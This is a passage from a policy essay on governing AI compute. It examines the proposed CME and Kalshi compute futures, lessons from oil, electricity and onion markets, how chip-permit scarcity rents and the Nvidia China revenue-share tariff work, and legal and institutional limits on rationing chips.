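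CME Group (2026) announced in August that trading would start on 5 October, "pending regulatory review". On 21 September the CFTC extended its review to 9 November because of "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). CME then agreed to a second delay of at least 60 days, which rules out a launch before January 2027. In return it wanted the CFTC to keep other regulated exchanges from listing similar contracts in the meantime.

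Several competitors are also waiting to launch contracts. Intercontinental Exchange is preparing contracts with the start-up Ornn. Nodal Exchange announced a plan with Compute Desk on 3 September, according to Li and colleagues. Transformer also mentions plans in Shanghai but gives no details. A Chinese company already bills customers by the "degree of compute", which equals 312 trillion operations a second for one hour. That unit could suit a futures contract.

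Prediction markets moved faster than the futures exchanges. In July, Kalshi, which lets people bet on events, launched forward curves for three Nvidia chips, which show the rent that traders expect at each future date (Markets Media, *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves*, 2026). In August, CME's chief executive complained that his exchange faced a long review while Kalshi already offered something similar (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026).

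In September the Trump administration ordered Kalshi to remove its AI price tracker, citing national security, according to *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker* (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026). In October Kalshi was still arguing for separate compute contracts on the H100, H200 and B200 rather than one universal unit, according to *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units* (Bulusu, 2026).

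In early December, people could bet on chip rental prices through prediction markets such as Polymarket, but compute futures were not yet trading on the large American exchanges.

### Why some futures markets last

Exchanges often launch futures contracts that hardly anyone trades. In 1984 the economist Dennis Carlton reviewed the history of these markets and concluded that a successful contract needs uncertain prices, a valuable trade with many participants, similar products whose prices move together, and prices free of government control. Deborah Black added in 1986 that a new contract must protect its users better than the tools they already have, by enough to make up for its thin early trading.

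| Condition | Crude oil in the 1980s | Electricity | GPU-hours in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain prices | Yes | Yes, with extreme peaks | Yes |
| Prices of similar units move together | Mostly | Within one region | Only loosely |
| Many independent buyers and sellers | Increasingly | Where governments opened the market | Many buyers, but a few large owners |
| Public prices for much of the trade | Increasingly | Yes, from grid operators | No |
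| Better than existing protection | Yes | Yes | Only for those without long contracts |

Xing applies Black's conditions to AI tokens and finds no other tool for managing the price risk. Buyers of GPU-hours do have one, because they can fix their price by renting chips for a year. Futures would mainly help companies that can't get or don't want such a contract.

In oil, a futures market grew as producers lost control of the price. In the 1970s OPEC's members sold most of their oil at official prices. Then new fields opened in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico, and consumers burned less oil. The New York Mercantile Exchange launched its crude oil contract in March 1983, the same month that OPEC cut its official price from $34 a barrel to $29. Saudi Arabia held back oil to support the price until late 1985, and by mid-1986 oil cost close to $10 a barrel. Within a few years most OPEC members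 were tying their prices to open-market prices.

Futures gave oil buyers a public price to compare with OPEC's, but OPEC lost control mostly because of new supply. Compute futures are unlikely to weaken Nvidia or the large cloud companies much while customers have few other suppliers. Futures can also coexist with limits on supply, as OPEC still sets quotas and oil traders try to predict them.

Electricity is the best evidence that a good doesn't have to be storable to have a futures market. Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange, dates from 1993, and Xing notes that electricity prices can briefly exceed 100 times their normal level because nobody has a stock to sell. The first American electricity futures, launched in 1996 for delivery in the western states, attracted too little trading and closed within about six years. Later contracts that paid cash according to the prices of PJM, the eastern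 grid operator, did much better. PJM runs an auction for the whole region and publishes the results, so traders don't have to trust a sample of private deals, but nobody runs such an auction for compute. Enron tried to create a market in internet bandwidth, which can't be stored either, and failed.

Onions are the standard case of a futures market that went wrong. In 1955 two traders bought nearly all the onions available in Chicago, then bet on a fall in the price and flooded the market. A 50-pound bag that had cost $2.75 in August 1955 sold for 10 cents the following March, less than the empty bag was worth. Growers were furious, and Congress banned onion futures in 1958. The ban still stands, although two early studies found that onion prices had been steadier with futures than without them, and a later one found no clear difference. GPU-hours can't be stored, so traders couldn't hoard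 them like onions, but a large cloud company could withhold them, much as Enron's traders withheld electricity to raise prices in California.

### Prices as an early warning

If developers expected AI to start doing most of their research in 2028, they would want far more chips that year, and the price of compute contracts for 2028 should rise. Officials could then see roughly when traders expected the surge in demand. Oil prices show timing less clearly, because traders who expect a shortage next year buy oil now and store it, which raises today's price as well. Nobody can store a GPU-hour, so an expected surge would mainly raise the price of contracts for that date.

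CME says its compute futures will offer "a window into future AI spending", and the CFTC quotes Bandi's argument that they would reveal information about the future of the AI economy. Both are writing about business, so the idea that the prices could also warn of dangerous AI is an inference.

The warning would miss an individual dangerous project. Even if a developer fit a training run of 10^26 operations into one month, the run would use only about 0.6% of that month's world supply, and a developer with its own chips wouldn't need the rental market.

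A broad surge would be easier to see but hard to interpret. Rents for 2028 could rise because of better AI, an earthquake in Taiwan, a new export rule or a craze for AI videos. Better algorithms could raise or lower rents. In January 2025 investors feared that DeepSeek's efficient methods would reduce demand for chips, but developers may spend the savings on more compute. Given how much progress Kaplan attributes to algorithms, a leap in capability might begin while rents were falling.

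Officials could rule out some explanations by watching chip production as well. If rents for 2028 rose while chipmakers were planning to produce more than before, a supply shortage would be an unlikely cause. The price would then be a reason to ask developers questions, though hardly enough to justify a pause. Foreign governments could also see the price, which may be one reason the administration objected to Kalshi's tracker.

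### What cloud companies would have to reveal

A futures market could also make some information about capacity public. The CFTC asked whether listed contracts would make providers more or less willing to disclose how many of their chips are in use or booked. It also asked whether an exchange should have to share information with every cloud company whose rental prices are used in the index. The CFTC has not adopted either idea as a rule.

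A futures market in compute might help safety by letting regulators learn about neoclouds that are too small to attract much attention now. But records of rents and chip types don't show what customers are computing. Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, told Transformer that the agency has no authority over the technology companies that supply the prices.

Futures might even make some companies more secretive. A cloud company that knows a large block of its chips will soon be free can profit by selling futures before anyone else finds out, and American law generally lets commodity businesses trade on what they know about their own operations.

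The CFTC requires brokers and exchanges to report traders with large positions. It would therefore notice a developer that suddenly bought protection for hundreds of thousands of chips, unless the developer avoided the exchange. This could be a useful clue for officials who monitor AI, if the law let the CFTC share it with them. A regulated American market would be better for this purpose than a foreign one. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the CFTC that trading might move offshore if the United States had no market.

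### Insurance against a pause

Data centre owners have good reason to oppose a pause in AI training, because many of their chips would stand idle. Futures could reduce their losses. For example, a neocloud that rents out 10,000 H100s at $2.50 an hour each would lose $43.8 million if a six-month pause pushed the rent down to $1.50, even if it still found customers for every chip. If it had sold futures for half its capacity at $2.50, it would get half of that back. It might then oppose the pause less strongly.

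A limit on chip production would instead raise chip rents, so cloud companies would gain and their customers would need the protection. A university that had bought futures could continue its safety research through the shortage, as long as it could still find chips to rent.

Supporters of compute futures write about protection from price swings. The idea that futures could also make a pause easier to accept is an inference from how the contracts work. But futures only transfer losses, so whoever took the other side of the neocloud's trade would lose $21.9 million in the pause and gain a reason to oppose it. Futures would reduce opposition if the losses moved from a few well-connected companies to thousands of investors who hardly noticed them, but a handful of powerful trading firms could end up with the losses instead.

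The contracts might also fail when a pause began. If nearly all rentals stopped, there would be no prices from which to calculate the index. In March 2022 the price of nickel more than doubled within hours, and the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and cancelled that morning's trades, so some traders never received their gains. For futures to insure against a pause, the exchange would need to write rules for that situation beforehand.

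### Faster building and fragile finance

The best-supported effect of compute futures is easier borrowing for data centre builders, which works against the goal of slowing AI. Exchanges and traders present this as a main benefit of the contracts.

The savings on interest alone may be small. If futures cut the interest rate on a $3 billion loan for 100,000 H100s by two percentage points, the owner would save $60 million a year. At $2.50 an hour, the same chips could earn almost $2.2 billion a year in rent, so the saving would be less than 3% of revenue. While chip factories are full, cheaper loans would mostly move chips from one buyer to another. They would add more to production later, especially if lenders began to finance companies that they now turn away. The large cloud companies, which own most of the chips, can raise money without a futures market.

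Futures could also make a crash worse. If rents collapsed, losing traders would need cash immediately and might sell other investments to get it. Rama Cont, a professor of mathematical finance at Oxford, told Transformer that the greater danger is the debt behind the data centres, which would exist even without futures. A crash might slow AI for a while, but its timing would be unpredictable, and it could leave safety researchers without funding too.

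Compute futures are unlikely to unite investors against AI limits, because every contract has a buyer and a seller with opposite interests. Shareholders in AI companies, by contrast, nearly all want the industry to grow. The companies that build extra data centres with cheaper loans are more likely to resist limits, because they need years of high rents to repay their debts. This too is an inference, although oil and coal companies have often fought rules that threatened their investments.

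The regulator's priorities don't include slowing AI. Its chairman has called its programme a "Roadmap for Compute Market Dominance", according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts as CFTC Seeks Standards*. If safety officials want capacity reports or rules for a pause, they will probably have to ask for them before the regulator approves the contracts and the exchanges have customers to protect.

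### Tests before and after a launch

Kalshi's forward curves of July 2026 already allow a first test of whether prices can serve as a warning. Researchers could check whether the curves predicted H200 and B200 rents in each later month better than simply assuming that July's rents would stay the same. If they did no better, officials should not rely on them. If they did better, researchers could also check whether the curves moved before large new compute deals became public or only afterwards. A few months of prices from one boom would be weak evidence, so the test would need to run for several years.

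The CFTC could measure basis risk by asking a sample of start-ups and universities for their rental bills in confidence and calculating how closely the bills follow Silicon Data's indices. If the correlation were 0.9, the contracts would be useful to the smaller organisations that the AI Action Plan is meant to help, but if it were 0.5, they would mainly be a way to bet on Nvidia chips.

Once trading starts, researchers will be able to see how compute futures affect building by comparing the interest rates and loan sizes of neoclouds that rent out H100s and B200s with those of similar companies whose chips have no futures contract. If the first group borrows much more and builds faster, and futures prices are no use as a warning, compute futures will have sped up AI without making it safer.

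## Who gets the money and the power, and what the law allows

A limit on the supply of chips raises the price for every buyer, whereas futures only move money between traders. A government decides who collects the extra income, called scarcity rent, when it chooses how to share out the right to buy or sell chips. That choice also gives some companies a reason to defend the limit and others a reason to fight it.

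### Who collects $18 billion

Suppose customers buy 10 million chips a year at $30,000 each, and each chip costs $7,500 to make, which gives the maker roughly Nvidia's margin. If the government requires a permit for each chip sold and issues only 9 million, buyers will pay up to $32,000 per chip. The scarcity rent is then $2,000 on each of 9 million chips, or $18 billion a year. The chipmakers lose $22.5 billion of profit on the million chips they no longer sell.

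| How the limit works | Chipmakers | Buyers of the 9 million chips | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free permits for chipmakers | −$4.5 billion | −$18 billion | 0 |
| Free permits for past customers | −$22.5 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Permits sold at auction | −$22.5 billion | −$18 billion | +$18 billion |
| Tax of $2,000 a chip, no permits | −$22.5 billion | −$18 billion | +$18 billion |

The last three rows assume that chipmakers keep their own price at $30,000. A seller as strong as Nvidia might raise it to $32,000, and a permit would then be worth nothing at auction.

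Giving free permits to past customers would benefit the biggest cloud companies. If permits went to companies in proportion to the compute they already own, the five largest would get 71% of them, worth about $12.8 billion a year. A new company would have to buy its permits from them.

The United States gave away a scarcity rent like this when it limited oil imports between 1959 and 1973. It gave refiners free import rights, including inland refiners that had no use for foreign oil and traded their rights to coastal refiners. The rights were valuable because foreign oil was often more than a dollar a barrel cheaper than American oil. In 1970 a government task force advised President Nixon to replace the quotas with a tariff, which would have brought the money to the Treasury. The oil industry objected, and Nixon kept the quotas for three more years.

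People who pay for permits also defend the limit on them. New York fixed the number of its taxi licences in 1937 and charged about $10 for each. By 2014 they sold for around $1 million, and owners who had borrowed to buy one fought hard against ride-hailing apps. Permit holders might help preserve a safety limit, but they would also oppose relaxing it once the danger had passed. Permits that expire after a year would reduce this problem.

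Chipmakers lose money in every row of the table, so they would probably fight all four versions. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes how Nvidia's general counsel campaigned to sell more chips to China. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so the $10 million lobbying push equals about 11 minutes of sales.

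### A quarter of the sales to China

The US government already charges for permission to sell restricted chips. In August 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for 15% of the revenue. He had asked for 20%, but Jensen Huang negotiated a lower share (Fortune, 2025). Trump said he told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something", according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025).

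Trump and Huang bargained again over the more powerful H200. Huang told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that Trump first demanded 50% of China sales, and that he himself suggested 15% and accepted 25%. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) quotes the transcript.

The government collects this money as an import tariff, even though the chips are going to China. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but since January 2026 they have had to pass through the United States for testing by an outside laboratory. The importer pays 25% of their value on arrival. Chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses are exempt.

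American law makes it hard to charge the fee more directly. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a briefing for Congress, examines whether the tariff gets round these bans.

The administration bases the tariff on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that the law allowed him to charge the licence fees that had replaced oil import quotas. But those fees were meant to reduce imports, whereas the China-bound chips enter the United States only because the government requires them to be tested there. Supporters of the tariff reply that it does encourage domestic production,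 because Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips in the United States.

The ban on licence fees looks like the bigger problem, since the tariff and the new licence policy appeared a day apart and cover the same chips. No court seems to have interpreted that ban, and the companies that pay have little reason to ask one to, because the government could refuse the licences if they won. The Congressional Research Service found only a suit by two Nvidia shareholders, who wanted to see company records. Representative Gregory Meeks says Nvidia's general counsel considered the earlier H20 payments illegal, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026).

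So far the arrangement has raised little money. The Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to China. Selling them all at $30,000 each would have brought the government about $4.4 billion. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that sales have been minimal because both Washington and Beijing restrict them. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no Chinese revenue from data centre computing.

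### Does the money weaken the controls?

Critics worry that a government will be slower to stop chip sales if it earns money from them. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the leading Democrat on the House committee on China, criticized the 15% deal, saying the country should not gamble with national security to raise revenue.

Huang told Congress that he would have liked a lower percentage but saw the chance to compete in China as "a big gift". He estimated the lost Chinese market at about $100 billion a year. A quarter of that would be $25 billion, which is less than half a percent of federal spending but hundreds of times the export bureau's enforcement budget. Huang explained why Nvidia pays but did not address how the payments affect the government's judgement.

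Washington tightened its controls in November 2026 even though it stood to earn money from sales. This was an easy test because it had little money to lose. The temptation to allow sales would be greater if China started buying in large quantities and Congress came to rely on the income.

Whether a limit on chip sales raises or lowers government revenue depends on how the government collects the money. In the example above, a 25% share of all chip sales would bring in $75 billion a year without the limit and $72 billion with it. If the government auctioned permits instead, and each further million chips withheld raised the price by another $2,000, auction revenue would rise from $18 billion at 9 million chips to a peak of $50 billion at 5 million. A finance ministry that cared only about money would therefore loosen the limit if it took a share of sales and tighten it if it auctioned permits.

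Trump has also said publicly that he considered taking a government stake in Nvidia. As a shareholder, the government would lose money from any measure that reduced the company's profits, including limits on domestic sales.

### What the oil states gave away

Governments in the Middle East once earned oil revenue by hosting foreign companies. In 1901 Persia gave the British investor William Knox D'Arcy the sole right to look for oil in about three quarters of the country for 60 years. In return, Persia received £20,000 in cash, the same amount in shares and 16% of the profits. Other states signed similar concessions, giving up control over who could drill, how much oil to produce and what price to charge.

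*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) draws on this history to examine the AI services that foreign companies sell to governments. It describes how the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, used complicated royalty formulas to manage its disputes with Iran. Officials could argue over the formulas, which kept attention away from the larger question of who should control the oil.

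Host states later won a larger share. Saudi Arabia and the American-owned company Aramco agreed to split profits equally in 1950, following Venezuela's example. Aramco could subtract its Saudi taxes from its American ones, so the US Treasury bore much of the cost. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, but the British company organised a boycott, and in 1953 Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister responsible. Nationalisation went better in the 1970s, when oil was scarce and many states acted within a few years of one another. Saudi Arabia bought Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980.

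Yew and colleagues point out that foreign companies had mostly trained local staff to operate particular machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. Producing countries therefore still needed foreign experts after they took ownership of the oil.

### Buying "sovereign" AI

Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Yew and colleagues fear that countries that buy it will repeat the oil states' experience. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, but developers who learn one company's tools may find it hard to switch. Nvidia's NeMo software for building models is open source, but using it in a finished service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. American cloud companies can also cut off foreign customers, and American law can require the companies to hand over data.

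The paper suggests that governments measure how much skill they gain from such deals. Since its nationalisation, Aramco has scored its suppliers on local salaries, training and research. A similar score for AI deals could give more credit for teaching skills that apply to any company's chips.

This part of the comparison holds up fairly well, since skills matter in both industries and take years to build. The comparison of bargaining power is less convincing. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies came to buy a resource, whereas AI companies sell one. An oilfield could produce for decades after a state seized it, but the chips in a seized data centre would lose much of their value within a few years, and the state would need a foreign supplier to replace them. In that respect, buyers of AI are in a weaker position than the oil states were.

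Governments do have more choice, though, because they can buy from several chip designers, sign for a few years instead of 60 and run freely downloadable models. Saudi Arabia bought Aramco gradually and kept its foreign staff at work, which suggests that a country can reduce its dependence if it has time. Yew and colleagues studied companies' marketing and histories of oil, so their paper identifies the risk better than it shows how many customers it has affected.

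A supplier's power to cut off a customer is worrying, but the supplier could also use it to enforce AI safety conditions in other countries. The more often a supplier uses this power for commercial or political ends, though, the more reason its customers have to build machines that it cannot cut off.

### Agreements between competitors

If Nvidia and AMD agreed to make fewer chips for safety reasons, they would very likely break American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for safety.

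European law is somewhat more flexible, because it allows agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to customers. In 1999 the European Commission let washing machine makers agree to drop their least efficient models, since customers would save on electricity. But in 2013 the Dutch competition authority objected to a plan to close five old coal power stations, because it concluded that higher electricity prices would cost consumers more than the cleaner air was worth. To justify an agreement, chipmakers would have to estimate the value of lowering the risk from AI, which is much harder than estimating savings on electricity.

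Governments can protect companies that make such agreements from competition suits. After the oil crisis, Congress did this for oil companies that shared supplies under the International Energy Agency's emergency plans. The Defense Production Act offers a similar defence for agreements that the government sponsors, provided the Attorney General finds that nothing less restrictive would work. Officials used the Act during the Covid-19 pandemic to get more medical supplies to hospitals. It is less clear that the defence would cover an agreement to produce less.

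Companies that restrict supply are legally safer if a government orders them to do it than if they agree to it among themselves. Chinese makers of vitamin C fixed prices and limited exports, and in 2013 an American jury found that this had cost their customers about $54 million. The court tripled the damages, subtracted earlier settlements and ordered the companies to pay about $147 million. In 2021 an appeals court threw the case out because Chinese law had required the companies to fix prices and limit exports. TSMC could probably defend itself in the same way if Taiwan ordered it to cut output, but not if it had merely promised its competitors that it would.

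### The rare earths ruling

International trade law is stricter about exports than about production. A 1947 rule, now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, bars members from limiting exports by quota, with exceptions. The United States, the European Union and Japan used this rule against China's rare earth quotas and won in 2014.

China relied on the exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, which applies only if a country also restricts its own production or consumption. China did limit production, but the WTO panel found that the export quotas served industrial policy. The quotas made rare earths scarcer abroad and encouraged Chinese manufacturers to use more of them. The WTO's appeal judges upheld the result.

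Chips are not a natural resource, so a country that limited their export would need another exception, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. That exception might cover a safety limit, but a government that rationed sales to foreigners while its own companies bought freely would face the same objection China did.

The security exception covers "fissionable materials", so controls on uranium clearly qualify. Controls on chips have to fit one of its other clauses, which cover goods for military use and action in "war or other emergency in international relations". There is a reasonable case that export controls meant to keep chips from China's armed forces qualify. The case is weaker for a worldwide limit based on the danger of AI itself, unless governments persuaded a panel that AI had already caused an international emergency. In 2019 a panel ruled that it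 could check whether an emergency existed, and in 2022 another rejected the American claim that steel tariffs were a response to one.

A cap on production would be easier to defend under trade law than an export quota, because it would affect domestic and foreign buyers alike. Lawyers have long debated whether OPEC's production quotas break the rule against export limits, and no WTO panel has ruled on the question. Current American policy is more open to legal challenge, since it explicitly limits exports of H200s to half the number sold at home.

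In practice the WTO can do little to stop a large country. Its appeals body has not worked since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of judges, so a country that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing. China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, but it has since achieved far more by restricting its own exports of rare earths.

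### A body that shares out chips

A body able to ration compute could reward its political friends or protect established companies from new ones. American export licensing gives some idea of the risk. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The public learned these details only because the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a special legal power to release them, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) adds that the records do not show whether the chips were delivered.

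Even an honest body can come to favour well-organised groups. The Texas Railroad Commission exempted thousands of small, inefficient wells from its production cuts, which raised the cost of the state's oil but pleased many well owners, who were also voters.

Without a rationing body, private companies ration chips. Nvidia chooses among customers when it cannot supply them all, and five cloud companies own most of the world's compute. These companies are unelected and need not explain a refusal. However, a customer that Nvidia turns down can try Google or AMD, whereas a company refused by the only legal seller has no other legal supplier. A government can also combine control of chips with its police and tax powers.

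A compute reserve that buys most new chips would therefore be more dangerous than the present concentration, unless it had strong checks. An agency that could only delay very large orders on published safety grounds would be much less dangerous, because it would not affect most customers, and the developers it did affect are the ones best able to defend themselves in court.

### Checks on the people in charge

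Central banks offer one model for a compute authority. The law usually sets their goal, and their officials serve long terms so that a president or prime minister cannot easily replace them. If British inflation strays more than one percentage point from its 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England has to explain why in an open letter. A compute authority could have a target for something it controls, such as how fast the compute in use may grow, and publish a similar letter whenever it missed the target.

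The European Union's carbon market adjusts its supply of permits by formula, so officials have no discretion to favour anybody. If companies hold more than 833 million spare permits, a reserve withholds permits equal to 24% of the spare ones from future auctions. If they hold fewer than 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million. A formula would cope badly if a new AI model suddenly turned out to be dangerous, so a compute authority could follow one in ordinary times and depart from it only by a public vote with written reasons.

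These rules govern the total but do not prevent favouritism in deciding who gets the chips. An auction would help, provided no bidder could buy more than a fixed share. In the 1990s, American regulators auctioned radio frequencies to mobile phone companies and capped how many one company could hold in an area. The authority would still need to turn away unsafe bidders, who should be able to appeal to a court.

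Another check is a bill, described by the Congressional Research Service, that would require both houses of Congress to approve any licence to export certain chips to China. This would stop a president from settling the terms alone with a chief executive, although Nvidia could then lobby the 535 members of Congress.

### What courts and auctions could establish

Companies could find out at little expense how American competition law treats a safety agreement. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department in advance, and officials will say whether they would challenge it. A group of AI developers could submit a plan for a short, supervised pause in large training runs. The answer would not bind a court, but if officials refused to clear the plan, the developers would know that they need Congress to pass a law first.

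The tariff on China-bound chips may provide evidence about whether revenue makes the government more lenient in approving licences. If a court struck down the tariff and the government then approved far fewer licences without any new security concern, that would suggest the revenue had influenced its decisions. If approvals stayed about the same, the critics' worry would look less serious. Congress would have to publish licence records regularly for anyone to make this comparison.

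To test for favouritism, a government could try two ways of allocating the computing time it already gives to researchers. A panel of officials could award half, and the other half could be auctioned with a cap on each bidder and equal budgets for universities to bid with. After two years, outsiders could compare how many newcomers each method had served and how much useful safety research had resulted. If the panel kept choosing the same few institutions, that would be a strong reason not to give a similar panel control over the world's chips.
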